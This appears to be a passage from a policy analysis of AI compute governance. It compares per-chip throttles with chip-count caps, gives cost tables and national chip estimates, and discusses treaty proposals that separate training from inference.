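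The extra chips may also be useful for work that the per-chip limit doesn't restrict, whereas a limit on the number of chips restricts all work alike. With throttles like the Princeton ones, which have little effect on most non-AI programs, the owner of 50,000 chips might have several times as much capacity for scientific simulations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could also lift its limits for work that a regulator has approved, such as running a model known to be safe.

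Capping the number of chips doesn't limit the speed of a single answer, so if that speed is the concern, even a small fleet needs a per-chip limit.

### Whether a tight throttle makes counting unnecessary

The opposite objection is that a regulator could ignore the chip count and set the per-chip limit so low that nobody could afford enough chips to make up for it. Whether this works depends on how much output the owner wants to restore.

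The next table assumes that a throttled chip still costs $26,000, about the price of an H100, and includes only chip costs. The second row assumes that OpenAI used half of its estimated December 2025 fleet, or about 870,000 H100 equivalents, for inference.

| Unthrottled fleet to match | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $26 billion |
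| 870,000 chips | $113 billion | $226 billion | $2.3 trillion |

IFP forecast that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, worth about $365 billion at $53,000 each. A company that wanted the output of 10,000 unthrottled chips could buy enough throttled ones for less than 1% of that sum at *s* = 0.1, and for about 7% at *s* = 0.01. Cost alone would not stop a large company or a government from doing this.

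Matching OpenAI's inference fleet, by contrast, would cost more than half as much as a year's production of US chips at *s* = 0.1, and more than six times as much at *s* = 0.01. A tight throttle could therefore make the largest fleets too expensive to build for years, even without a limit on the number of chips. But this works only if manufacturers charge full price for throttled chips, and the protection weakens as chips improve. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a fixed 99% throttle will lose its effect on chip costs in 11 to 12 years.

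A very tight throttle reduces the need to count throttled chips, but it also makes unthrottled chips more valuable and more important to find. At *s* = 0.01, one unthrottled H100 does the work of 100 throttled ones, which would cost $2.6 million. A smuggler, or an engineer who found a way to disable the throttle, would have far more to gain from each chip than at present. Sixteen unthrottled H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, would do the work of 1,600 throttled chips.

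### Whether the total or its concentration matters

Both limits in the bound apply to totals, but *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that totals are the wrong measure for competition between countries. CSIS projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But it thinks China only needs to gather enough chips for one company to match the leading US training runs. The largest US training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips. CSIS judged that China could build one of that size and perhaps keep pace as US clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

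CSIS probably overestimated China's total. It projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, while the later estimates that McGuire collected put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 to 400,000. However, CSIS also left out smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity, which would raise the total. Counting chips makes concentration look easier than it is, because matching the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s takes about 670,000 H20s. The argument about concentration still holds if the total is much lower, because it requires far fewer than 4.6 million chips.

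The argument is strongest for training. Chips that train one model must exchange a lot of data throughout the run, so a million chips scattered across unconnected sites are less useful than 100,000 in one place. A country with fewer chips can therefore compete if it concentrates them. CSIS expects this to become harder by 2030, when training one leading model may take millions of chips. At that point, the national total would again determine which countries can compete.

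Inference doesn't need chips concentrated in one place the way training a large model does, so a country with three times as many equally fast chips can run three times as many copies of a model. CSIS describes a Chinese government plan to pool computing power across the country, much like an electricity grid. Such a network could work well for inference, though it would be poorly suited to training one large model.

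Aarne and Petrie expect that a country with more computing power could pull ahead of a rival that starts with equally good models, because AI systems can help with AI research. The concern here is how much inference one decision-maker can direct at one task. Capacity controlled by one company or government, even if spread across hundreds of buildings, is therefore more concerning than an equal national total divided among thousands of unrelated businesses.

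Rules can use this difference to restrict training while leaving inference mostly free. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry prompts and answers but not the data that training requires. A company with 50,000 chips would have about 390 such groups. It could not use them efficiently to train one large model, but it could run at least one copy of a model in each group and produce nearly as many tokens as before.

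*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, but it allows people to keep using existing models. Sixteen H100s running at full 16-bit speed would need two years to reach the upper limit, so a small unmonitored site is of little use for a banned training run, though it could produce tens of thousands of tokens per second from its first day.

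The distinction may become less useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that better distributed training methods could let several sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. They also expect that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and any further training after a model's main training run. If training no longer depends on one large cluster, a limit on cluster size will fail for training as it already does for inference, and regulators will need to know each party's total for both.
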